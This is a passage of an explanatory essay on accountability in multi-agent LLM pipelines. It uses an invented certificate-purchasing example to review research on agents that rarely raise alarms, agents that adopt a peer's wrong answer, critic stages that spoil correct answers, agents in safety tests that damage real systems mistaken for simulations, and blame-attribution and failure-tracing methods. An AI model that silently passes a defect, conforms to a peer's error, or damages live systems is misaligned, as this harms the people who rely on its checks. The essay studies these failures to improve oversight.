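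How often agents raised an alarm depended heavily on the model and the kind of defect. When Arslan screened seven other low-cost models, five raised an alarm on fewer than 5% of calls, and three never did so in 300 calls, compared with rates of 17.1% and 12.5% for the two models in the main experiment. If an agent never raises an alarm, its silence is no evidence that the record is sound. Arslan dropped another type of defect before the experiment because both main models flagged it every time. A purchasing company that tested its agent only with obvious defects of that type would greatly overestimate the agent's ability to catch defects.

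Arslan originally asked whether agents behave like bystanders who each expect somebody else to call for help. Some agents received a paragraph making each of them responsible for reporting problems, while others were told that the group shared the responsibility. The data didn't support Arslan's preregistered prediction that shared responsibility would do more damage in longer chains, where more companies were involved.

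Arslan measured how much more often a pipeline raised an alarm about a defective record than about a clean one. The effect Arslan was looking for was +0.9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and −1.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both confidence intervals included zero. This result covers only one paragraph of wording and two small models, but it offers little encouragement to a company that hopes to solve the problem by writing "you are personally responsible" into every agent's prompt.

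### Adopting a peer's wrong answer

In many pipelines, unlike Arslan's, agents see each other's conclusions. In 2026, Hao and colleagues studied the effect of this in debates where several agents discuss a question and their positions converge. According to Arslan's summary, they found that in 57–77% of cases of one kind of convergence, which they call strict conformity, the agent switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Even reasoning with no content led agents that otherwise resisted their peers to adopt errors in 20–39% of cases.

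Of the conforming changes, 57–77% went from right to wrong, so these agents would have done better to keep their own answers. At 57%, at most 43 of every 100 such changes can go from wrong to right, a net loss of at least 14 correct answers. At 77%, the net loss is at least 54. These percentages cover only conforming changes, so they don't mean that agents abandon most of their correct answers.

Whether an agent should give way to another depends on how accurate each one is. Suppose checker Z judges 90% of certificates correctly, checker Y judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Each can answer only "valid" or "expired", so when they disagree, exactly one is right. The probability that Z is right and Y is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Z is therefore right in 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, of their disagreements, so if it always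 gave way to Y, that share of its changes would be from right to wrong.

The calculation treats Y's answer as evidence, weighted by Y's reliability. If Y were right 95% of the time, Z should defer to Y unless it had a special reason not to. But an agent in a pipeline seldom knows either number. The result on empty reasoning also suggests that agents can respond to the mere presence of an argument, which is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

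This conformity differs from obedience, because an agent can refuse every instruction from its peers, as both companies' rules allow, and still be swayed by their answers. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about such inputs, and conforming in this way is a failure to do so.

The obvious precaution for the purchasing company is to have Y and Z judge each certificate before either sees the other's verdict. This would stop one checker's mistake from spreading to the other through the conversation, though it wouldn't remove errors they share for other reasons, such as similar training. Models that audit a pipeline after a failure are similarly vulnerable because they often repeat the conclusions in the agents' own reports.

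### Do later stages repair errors or add them?

Many pipelines have a later stage meant to improve on an earlier one. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests a common three-role arrangement. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the problem, and a critic reviews the result and either keeps or replaces it to give the final answer.

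Barrak tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model in eight combinations on 673 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 263 came from AGIEval, a collection of standardised exam questions, and the rest covered programming and logic. Every question had a known answer, so Barrak could record a repair whenever a stage replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and harm whenever it replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

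The published rates look small because they are shares of all the questions, including the many whose answers were already right when they arrived. Claude, the best executor, has a repair rate of 10.01%, and every other rate is below 6%. The paper describes the rates as aggregated over all the experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval. The counts for that set add up exactly to the number of wrong final answers that Barrak reports, and they show much more clearly what happened in the 2,104 runs.

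| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) |

The planners got 377 questions wrong, and 228 of those were still wrong after two later stages, even though both stages were also given the question. Each later stage corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers it received and made very few right answers wrong.

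As an executor, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, while GPT-4o repaired fewer than one in ten. Claude's success partly reflects whose errors it received. Many came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and another model could often correct those. GPT-4o mostly had to correct its own errors, and its low repair rate fits the earlier evidence that models judge their own mistakes poorly.

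Whether such a critic helps depends on how accurate the earlier stages are. Suppose a critic that repairs 27% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones reviewed 1,000 reports from X's tool, which gets 2% of certificates wrong. It would repair about 5 of the 20 wrong reports and spoil about 10 of the 980 right ones, leaving about 25 errors instead of 20. At these rates, a critic reduces the number of errors only if more than about 3.6% of what it receives is wrong. The exact rates for certificates would differ from those for exam questions, but the same calculation applies to any stage that can replace an answer.

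A checker that can only block an order is safer in this respect than a critic that can rewrite answers. If the checker wrongly objects to a good certificate, the order is delayed and someone looks into it, but if a critic changes a correct "expired" to "valid", the part gets ordered. The spoiling rate in Barrak's experiment corresponds to the false-alarm rate in the checking formula, but a spoiled answer could lead to an injury.

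Barrak also ran simpler pipelines, in which each stage received only the question and the current answer. Some of these did far worse. Gemini alone answered 126 of the 127 programming questions correctly. When Gemini took the first two roles and GPT-4o the last, the pipeline got only 91 right, close to the 88 that GPT-4o got alone. GPT-4o apparently discarded dozens of correct answers. With a structured handoff, in which each stage received validated answers in a consistent format, the same models in the same order got 125 right.

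Gains like this one seem to come at least partly from something other than the structured handoff, which Barrak credits for them. In the structured pipelines, GPT-4o got 89% of the programming questions right as planner, compared with 69% when it answered alone. The planner goes first and receives no output from other models, so a better handoff can't have helped it. The structured runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the question was presented or how the answer was extracted. The scoring may have failed to read some of the correct answers that GPT-4o seemed to throw away.

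These experiments don't test how current models behave as agents, which is what matters most to a company buying one now. Barrak's three models date from 2024 and 2025, and they chose between lettered options instead of placing orders. Arslan used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only as auditors. Newer models may well notice more errors, but they could also be harder to correct because strong models share many errors.

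### When the false premise is about the test

An agent also depends on what others tell it, or let it assume, about which systems it may access and whether those systems are real. This is especially important in safety tests, where developers give agents tasks that would be harmful outside a sealed environment.

Tests can reach real systems, as they did in the Medicare breach and, according to CNA, in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that mistakes a live server for a practice target can do real damage while following its instructions.

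In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to act as if side effects will be real, even if they are probably in a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. It explained that a test measures a model's behaviour properly only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. The rule is also a sensible precaution, because an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation may break into someone's computer, while the opposite mistake wastes some time.

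The rule has an exception for models explicitly told otherwise. A tester might say that every system on the network is simulated and that the agent needn't worry about damage. If someone has misconfigured the network so that it includes real systems, the exception removes the precaution when it is needed. The tester has authority to set the task, but whether the network is simulated is a question of fact, and the tester can be wrong about it in the same way that X's "valid" can be wrong.

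An agent could still look for signs that a supposed practice target is real. A practice target probably wouldn't have a government agency's web address or respond to searches with up-to-date public statistics. But these signs are weaker than an expired date beside the word "valid", because a good simulation would imitate them, and an agent that stopped at every realistic detail would be impossible to test. OpenAI more generally advises agents to ask for confirmation before an action with serious consequences when something doesn't fit. That works only if somebody is there to answer, and a test that runs thousands of agents overnight may have nobody watching.

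The people who set up the test can find out much more easily than the agent whether the test environment is connected to an outside network. They can inspect the network settings, try to reach an outside address before the agent starts, and block the connection if the attempt succeeds. The agent has to infer whether there is a connection from information that the same people chose to give it.

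## How can responsibility be divided among components?

Harm from a pipeline usually has several causes. In the purchasing example, vendor X's tool reported an expired certificate as valid, the agent requested the order, and checkers Y and Z both approved the report. Computer scientists have used theories of causation and cooperative game theory to quantify contributions like these, and the purchasing example is small enough to work out by hand.

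### When no single change would have helped

Under the "but for" test, the usual first test of causation, X's report and the agent's request are both causes of the order. Neither checker's pass is a cause, although objections from both checkers would have blocked the order.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes the same problem in an election that one candidate wins 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so on the "but for" test no vote caused it. The paper uses a broader definition, which Halpern had worked out with Judea Pearl, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change in the other circumstances. If five of the eleven had voted for the loser, any of the remaining six could have swung the election, so all eleven votes count as causes.

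The definition limits which changes one may imagine, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and breaks it. Her throw is a cause of the break, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, if the ordering software released each order as soon as one checker passed it, and Y finished first, Z's pass would not be a cause of the order, even if Z made exactly the same mistake as Y.

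### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern add a measure of degree. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given act. The act's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 if the act isn't a cause at all. In the 11–0 election five other votes have to change first, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the six winning voters scores 1.

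In the purchasing example, X's report and the agent's request each score 1, because the order depended on both of them as things stood. Y's pass scores 1/2, because the order would have depended on it only if Z had objected, so *k* is 1. Z's pass scores 1/2 for the same reason.

Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since the score measures how close an act came to deciding the outcome. Engineers can use the score because a component that scores 1 is a single point of failure. But it ignores other differences that people care about. A vote for the winner scores 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, although a winning voter in the larger election could fairly say that 99 other people voted the same way.

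### Blame and the probabilities behind it

These scores assume that all the facts are known, but the parties had to act before they knew the facts. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, degree of blame, as the responsibility one would expect an act to have, given the probabilities before it:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times (\text{responsibility in situation } s)$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the shooting, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

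Suppose the purchasing agent's information supported a 5% chance that the certificate was invalid, and both checkers had already passed the report. If the certificate was invalid, the request would be fully responsible for a bad order, and if it was valid, there would be no bad order. The agent's blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. Now suppose that reading the date field would have raised the probability to 90%. The agent's blame is then 0.9 if we judge it by what it should have known. The act and the injury are the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether they use what the agent knew or what it should have known.

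The formula doesn't determine that choice. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor believed, the blame for the patient's death is zero. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure, and relative to that knowledge the blame is high. In the purchasing case, someone has to decide how much checking was reasonable before applying the formula. The answer may differ between parties. If the application dropped the date, 5% may be the right figure for the model and 90% for the people who configured the application.

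A third possibility is to divide responsibility using the probabilities as they stand after the harm. Suppose spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so damages might be set at $100. In the purchasing example, everyone knows after the injury that the certificate had expired, so the agent's blame rises to 1 regardless of what information it had at the time.

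Under this measure, a checker can bear almost as much blame as the agent, even when the other checker is reliable. Suppose Y passes a certificate that has a 5% chance of being bad, and Z independently catches nine bad certificates in ten. If the certificate is bad and Z objects, Y's pass alone lets the order through and scores 1. If Z passes it too, Y's pass scores 1/2. Y's blame is therefore 0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0475, compared with the agent's 0.05. Z's reliability increases Y's blame under this blocking rule, because Z's objections have no effect unless Y objects too. Vendor Y therefore can't excuse a careless pass by pointing out that Z is very reliable.

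### The cost of doing better

Neither measure accounts for how hard it would have been to act differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him.

Their measure compares the act with each available alternative. Let δ be the amount by which the alternative would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome (or zero, if it wouldn't have), and let *C* be the extra cost of the alternative (or zero, if it costs no more). Then the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

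$$\delta \times \frac{N - C}{N}$$

and the overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how much they matter: the larger *N* is, the less a high cost excuses.

Suppose an order placed without a check has a 5% chance of being bad, and phoning the certificate's issuer would reduce that to 1%, so δ is 0.04. If the call costs $30 and *N* is $100, the blameworthiness of not calling is 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028. If *N* is $1,000, it is about 0.039. Comparing two dates costs almost nothing, so cost would hardly excuse skipping that check, whatever the value of *N*.

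This resembles Learned Hand's test of negligence, but it gives a degree instead of a yes or no. It also requires more judgment from the person applying it, because Hand's test includes the size of the loss, while here that can enter only through *N*. The $30 cost of a phone call reduces blame by the same share for a shelf bracket as for a walkway bracket, unless someone chooses a larger *N* for the walkway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this choice is somewhat subjective.

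Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also found a problem with groups. If every fisherman in a village justifiably expects the others to overfish, holding back would save nothing, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness when the fish run out. The checkers are in the same position if each vendor knows that the other's model passes everything. An objection from Y would then change nothing, so Y's blameworthiness is zero, and so is Z's. Chockler and Halpern's measure would still give each of them half the probability that the certificate was bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest working out the group's blameworthiness as if the group were one agent, then dividing it among the members. They think Chockler and Halpern's ideas could help with the division but leave the details to further research.

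### Shares that add up to one

If several parties have to split one loss, their shares must add up to the total. A standard way to calculate such shares in game theory is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

We can start with a version of the pipeline in which every component acts properly, then introduce the four faulty acts one at a time. The act that first makes the faults sufficient for a bad order counts as decisive. An act's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible sequences of introducing the acts, which here is the fraction of sequences in which it is decisive.

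Four acts can join in 24 orders. Y's pass is decisive only if X's report and the agent's request have already joined and Z's pass hasn't. That happens in two orders, so Y and Z each have a share of 2/24, or 1/12. X's report is decisive in the six orders in which it comes last, and in four in which it comes third, after the request and one of the passes. Its share is 10/24, or 5/12, and the agent's request has the same share.

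For *n* parties, if *v(S)* is the harm that the faults of a group *S* are enough to produce, the general formula for party *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* now stands for the set of all the parties. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

The four shares add up to one because every order has exactly one decisive act. Chockler and Halpern's scores add up to three. They need not add up to one, because each score measures the responsibility of one act separately and isn't a share of a total.

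The shares depend heavily on the blocking rule. If either checker could block an order alone, a bad order would need all four faults, and each act would have a share of 1/4. Each checker's share would triple, and X's would fall from 5/12 to 1/4, even though every component had behaved as before. The purchasing company therefore affects how responsibility is divided among its suppliers when it chooses the rule.

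### What can one ask of a blame rule?

The Shapley value is only one of several possible rules. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared five of them for agents that work together over many steps. The blame to divide is the gap between the best performance the agents could have achieved together and the performance expected from the way they behave. Among the properties one might want from a rule are these:

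- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole gap.
- Validity: the blame never adds up to more than the gap.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that makes no difference gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that works better, given what the others do.

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule for dividing blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity all at once. The Shapley value satisfies all but the last, so an agent's share of the blame can rise when its performance improves.

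In an invented example, an agent can either refer a doubtful certificate to a human reviewer or do a rough check itself. A referral saves $10,000 if the reviewer looks at it and nothing otherwise, while the rough check saves $2,000 either way. The reviewer never looks. If the agent refers the certificate, the pair saves $10,000 less than it could have, and the Shapley value assigns $1,000 of that shortfall to the agent and $9,000 to the reviewer. If the agent does the rough check, the shortfall drops to $8,000, but each is assigned $4,000. The agent's blame quadruples even though it made the more useful choice, because the reviewer could no longer have eliminated the shortfall alone.

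Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every group of agents, this rule takes the loss that the group could have avoided by acting optimally and splits it equally among the members who can affect the outcome. It then averages over all the groups. In the invented case, the rough check lowers the agent's blame from about $2,330 to about $1,330. However, the rule guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, and it usually leaves part of the gap unassigned.

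Applied to the purchasing example, with the whole loss set to one, the rules disagree considerably.

| Measure | X's tool | Purchasing agent | Checker Y | Checker Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Average participation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11/60 | 11/60 | 13/15 |

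Marginal contribution quantifies the "but for" test by measuring how much one agent could have improved the outcome alone. It satisfies performance monotonicity, but here it assigns blame totaling twice the actual loss, and none of it to the checkers. Triantafyllou and colleagues saw both faults in a four-agent simulation. The rule assigned too much total blame when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and no blame when at least two had to act together.

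Investigators may also be unsure how an agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They name this requirement after William Blackstone, the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to meet it is to give each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence. In their simulations, Shapley values calculated from a best guess of how agents behave were typically too high. The cautious version never gave an agent too much blame, but it assigned less as uncertainty grew. This caution seems fair to X if nobody can establish how its tool behaves, but it would also give X a reason to keep poor records.

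These rules measure average performance, but the injured person is concerned with one order. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) attributes responsibility for specific events in a sequence of decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that there is no single best rule. In the table, Y's share more than doubles from the Shapley value to average participation, so a vendor would probably care which rule a contract used.

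### Estimating shares from one run

Calculating a Shapley value normally requires knowing what every group of components would have done without the others. That takes seven runs for three agents, one for each non-empty group, and 1,023 runs for ten. Language models can also respond differently to the same input, which makes the comparisons noisy.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to get the shares from the record of a single run. A language model finds the statements that earned or lost points in the final output and traces each one back through the agents that introduced, repeated or transformed its sources. This produces a logical formula for which agents were enough to support each statement. For the bad order, the formula would be "report AND request AND (Y's pass OR Z's pass)". Writing *r*,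 *a*, *y* and *z* for the four acts, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, it becomes

$$ray + raz - rayz$$

Each term is then split equally among its members. The report gets 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, and Y's pass gets 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before.

In a test on 50 medical questions with three agents, the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with those from the full calculation. The correlation was 0.575 for leave-one-out, which reruns the system without each agent in turn, and 0.479 for a language model that judged each agent's contribution. The method used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full calculation, consistent with replacing seven runs with one. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

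This test had favourable conditions. The agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, and the main analysis left out scoring criteria on which the automated judge had given inconsistent verdicts. The judge's votes were split for at least one group of agents on 22% of a sample of 206 criteria.

Jiang and colleagues also put errors into the agents' outputs in four more complex workflows. Errors from agents with larger shares tended to do more damage, with an average correlation of 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. In some cases, though, an agent that had contributed little could still ruin the result. Replacing the language model that read the records mostly preserved the agents' ranking but changed the size of their shares, so the method looks better suited to finding components worth investigating than to dividing costs among them.

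Leave-one-out has the same weakness as the "but for" test. If three agents give the same perfect answer, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three get no credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third. The single-run method avoids this in principle, but it can miss shared failures. In one case, all three agents failed to advise clearly against cannabinoid patches, and the method assigned the whole failure to the one that discussed them hesitantly. This weakness is serious in cases like the purchase, where the main fault was that nothing compared two dates. Such an omission may leave no statement in the record to trace.

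### Which model, and which person?

Every figure for the purchasing example depends on the assumption that the agent would not have ordered the part if X's tool had reported the expiry. If the agent ignores such reports, X's report may not be a cause at all. Assumptions like this are inputs to the measures, and checking them is a separate task that usually involves rerunning the pipeline or studying its records.

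People who agree on all the facts can still choose different models. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there isn't necessarily a right one and considers this an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model describes the world better. The purchasing company, for instance, might prefer the model with four acts because it treats the company's blocking rule only as a fixed background condition. Suppose instead that the choice of rule counts as a fifth act, and that the proper choice would have let either checker block an order. The rule then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, like each checker. The Shapley shares become 7/20 each for the report and the request, and 1/10 each for the two passes and the rule.

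The shares also depend on how finely one divides the software. If the purchasing agent consists of two subagents, one that selects the part and one that places the order, and both have to go wrong, the Shapley value gives each subagent 3/10. Together they have 6/10, compared with 5/12 for the undivided agent, and X's share falls to 3/10, although nobody has behaved any differently. A contract that divided losses by component would therefore reward a company for describing its own software as one component and its suppliers' software as many.

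None of these scores shows who should answer for a component. Responsibility for the agent's 5/12 could fall on the developer that trained the model, the firm that wrote its instructions, or the purchasing company, which gave it permission to place orders. If the model missed a date in its input, the developer and the firm may have the most to explain. If the company's own application dropped the date, whoever configured the application has to explain the error. A share of responsibility also doesn't necessarily determine how much anyone has to pay. Chockler and Halpern point out that if Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, American law may let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy.

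## Can a failure be traced to the component that caused it?

The shares of responsibility in the purchasing example are based on the assumption that X's tool misreported the certificate and both checkers missed it. An investigator wouldn't know this at the start. They would have a failed order and a trace, which is a chronological record of the pipeline's inputs, outputs and actions, and would need to find which component went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. Since 2025, many have tried to get language models to do it because reading long traces by hand is slow.

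### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual form. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones adjust. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone has corrected agent *i*'s action at step *t*. The error is decisive if

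$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

A run can contain several decisive errors, in which case Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

This is the "but for" test with a tie-break. In the purchasing example, X's report and the agent's request are both decisive, and the tie-break assigns the whole failure to X because its report came first. That may help an engineer who wants one place to start, but coming first doesn't make X more at fault than the agent. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses a different convention. It treats a tool's output as part of the step in which an agent called the tool, and always holds the agent that took the step responsible. Under that convention, the purchasing agent, not X, would be responsible for X's false report.

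Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm built most of the systems, each for a single task, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and some have more than 100 steps.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained why. They had doubts about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those cases until they all agreed, then checked each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours. The experts worked from the logs, so a "decisive" label records what they thought correcting that step would have achieved.

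Early automated results were poor. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Showing the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with an average score of 53.5%, while going step by step worked best for naming the step, with an average of 14.2%. Picking a step at random would have averaged 11.6%.

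An even simpler rule, blaming the longest step in each log, did better. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports that this rule identifies the correct step about 18% of the time in the algorithm-built systems and 19% in the hand-built one. The latter figure is more than twice the best score of Zhang and colleagues' three methods on the hand-built system's logs.

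The same methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, and the experts agreed. A company could use such a result to decide which component to repair first. But the person injured by the failed parts needs to know what happened with one order, and the methods did badly on individual failures.

### What changed in 2026

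The best result for the full set of Who&When logs in 2026 comes from a method that follows information through the run. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, named the right agent in 72.3% of the logs and the right step in 52.7%, using the model GLM-5.2. When they simply gave the same model the whole log, it scored 62.5% and 17.9%. The improvement therefore came from the procedure, which has four stages:

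1. Map which later steps used the output of which earlier ones.
2. List every step that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. For each of these, trace where its information came from and whether later steps corrected the problem or passed it on.
4. Choose the step at which a correct action was possible and would have turned the failure into a success.

In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the system answered that the lists shared five films, when the correct number was six. DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the experts had. If the expiry date was in its model's input, the purchasing agent made the same kind of mistake, because it too failed to use information it had.

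Newer models didn't solve the problem by themselves. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five recent models given the logs directly found the right step in only 3–12% of the hand-built system's runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found it in 32.8% of those runs using GPT-4o, the model that had done so badly in 2025. Its method traces how errors spread and looks for loops in which agents repeat an action that isn't working.

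Tracing failures also takes less processing than it used to. Luo and colleagues report slightly higher step accuracy than the best competing method in each of their main tests, with 66–90% less text for the model to process. A company that wanted to investigate every failed order might care more about that reduction than about the gain in accuracy.

Scores also depend heavily on how the failures arose. *ReCast* (2026) reports that researchers built a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail. The cause of each failure is therefore known. On 300 of these cases, GLM-5.2 found the right step 69.7% of the time just by reading the whole log, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. DeFA raised this to 80.3%. One planted error in an otherwise good run is probably easier to spot than the decisive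 one among several natural mistakes. Who&When Pro has more certain labels, but an accident investigator is more likely to face a log like those in Who&When.

These methods also assume that the cause of a failure appears in the log. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. In the purchasing example, the company decided long before the run to block an order only when both checkers object, so no step contains that decision. A method that must choose a step can attribute the failure to X, the agent or a checker, but not to the person who wrote the rule.

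### Blaming the checker that missed it

Sometimes a later error is a better one to blame than the first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact but a later component is supposed to catch such errors, the run is still recoverable, so they blame the checker, at the step where it misses the error, rather than the agent.

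This rule can blame one checker for the purchase but not the other, even though both make the same mistake. Suppose Y reviews X's report before Z does, and nobody has told the purchasing agent to check dates itself. X's error is recoverable at first, because two checkers could still catch it. But the software blocks an order only if both object, so nothing can stop the order once Y passes the report. The rule therefore blames Y alone, although Z passes the report a moment later. If either checker could block an order by itself, failure would become inevitable only when Z also passed the report, and the rule would blame Z instead.

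So the rule of Zhang and colleagues assigns the whole failure to X, and the rule of Chen and colleagues assigns it to Y, whose Shapley share was only 1/12. One argument for blaming Y is that the company used it to catch this kind of error. Improving Y also makes sense because a better checker would catch other tools' mistakes too. But the rule of Chen and colleagues clears X because another component was meant to catch the error, and its result depends on what each component's job was. If Y was meant to check only the format of reports, it missed nothing it was supposed to catch, and a trace may not record that this was its job.

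Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer can't reliably identify what caused the failure from the outputs alone. They built a dataset of 220 failed runs that includes each agent's inputs, its configuration and the design of the system. With this information, an agent that could search the trace identified the right step in 30% of cases and the right component in 66%. Without the inputs and the system information, it identified the right step in 17% and the right component in 54%. The 76% improvement reported in the paper is the relative gain in identifying the step, which is 13 percentage points.

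In the expired certificate case, a log of outputs alone wouldn't show whether the application had passed the date to the model, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the model had overlooked it.

Chen and colleagues also let the investigating agent rerun the system from a suspected step with a correction in place. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for a method that tests a causal claim directly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this kind of rerun, but most work on failure attribution relies on a person's or a model's opinion of what a correction would have done. Rerunning isn't always possible. For example, the purchasing company can't rerun the order if X has since replaced the model in its tool.

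### Do experts agree on the culprit?

A failure may not have a single cause, although assuming one makes attribution easy to score. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and flagged every step they thought had helped cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the flagged steps, two agreed on 27.8%, and just one expert flagged each of the remaining 56.1%.

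The experts differed partly because they had different ideas of a good run. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept an agent that starts by writing code. In the purchasing example, one expert could say that the agent failed when it didn't consult the issuer's register, and another could say that reading the date would have been enough. They would flag different steps even though they agreed on what happened in the log.

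In and colleagues conclude that models scored badly on earlier benchmarks because of the benchmarks' design, not because the models lacked ability. They compared each model's ranking of suspect steps with the experts' combined ranking, and every model did better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's logs, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scored 0.13. Combining models from different companies improved the ranking further.

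The labels can't explain all of the earlier failure, because DeFA nearly tripled GLM-5.2's step accuracy on Who&When without changing them. The experts' disagreement is also less damaging than it looks. They were flagging every faulty step, and people can disagree about the full list while agreeing on which step was mainly responsible for the failure.

There is some evidence that people can agree on which step caused a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked annotators to identify one critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on a customer service benchmark and 0.67 on long programming tasks. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A certificate check is probably closer to customer service, where an agent has fairly clear rules to follow, than to programming, where there are many acceptable solutions.

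Experts who seem to disagree about the cause of a failure are sometimes answering different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to it, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided it. One expert could name X's report as the origin while another named a checker's approval as the last good chance to stop the order, and both could be right. Anyone who uses such a finding to decide who pays needs to know which question the expert was answering.

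### An auditor that repeats accusations

So far the investigator has had at least part of the trace. When a pipeline crosses company boundaries, each company may hand over only a report on its own part that gives its view of who was to blame. Arslan tested what happens when a model has to work from such reports.

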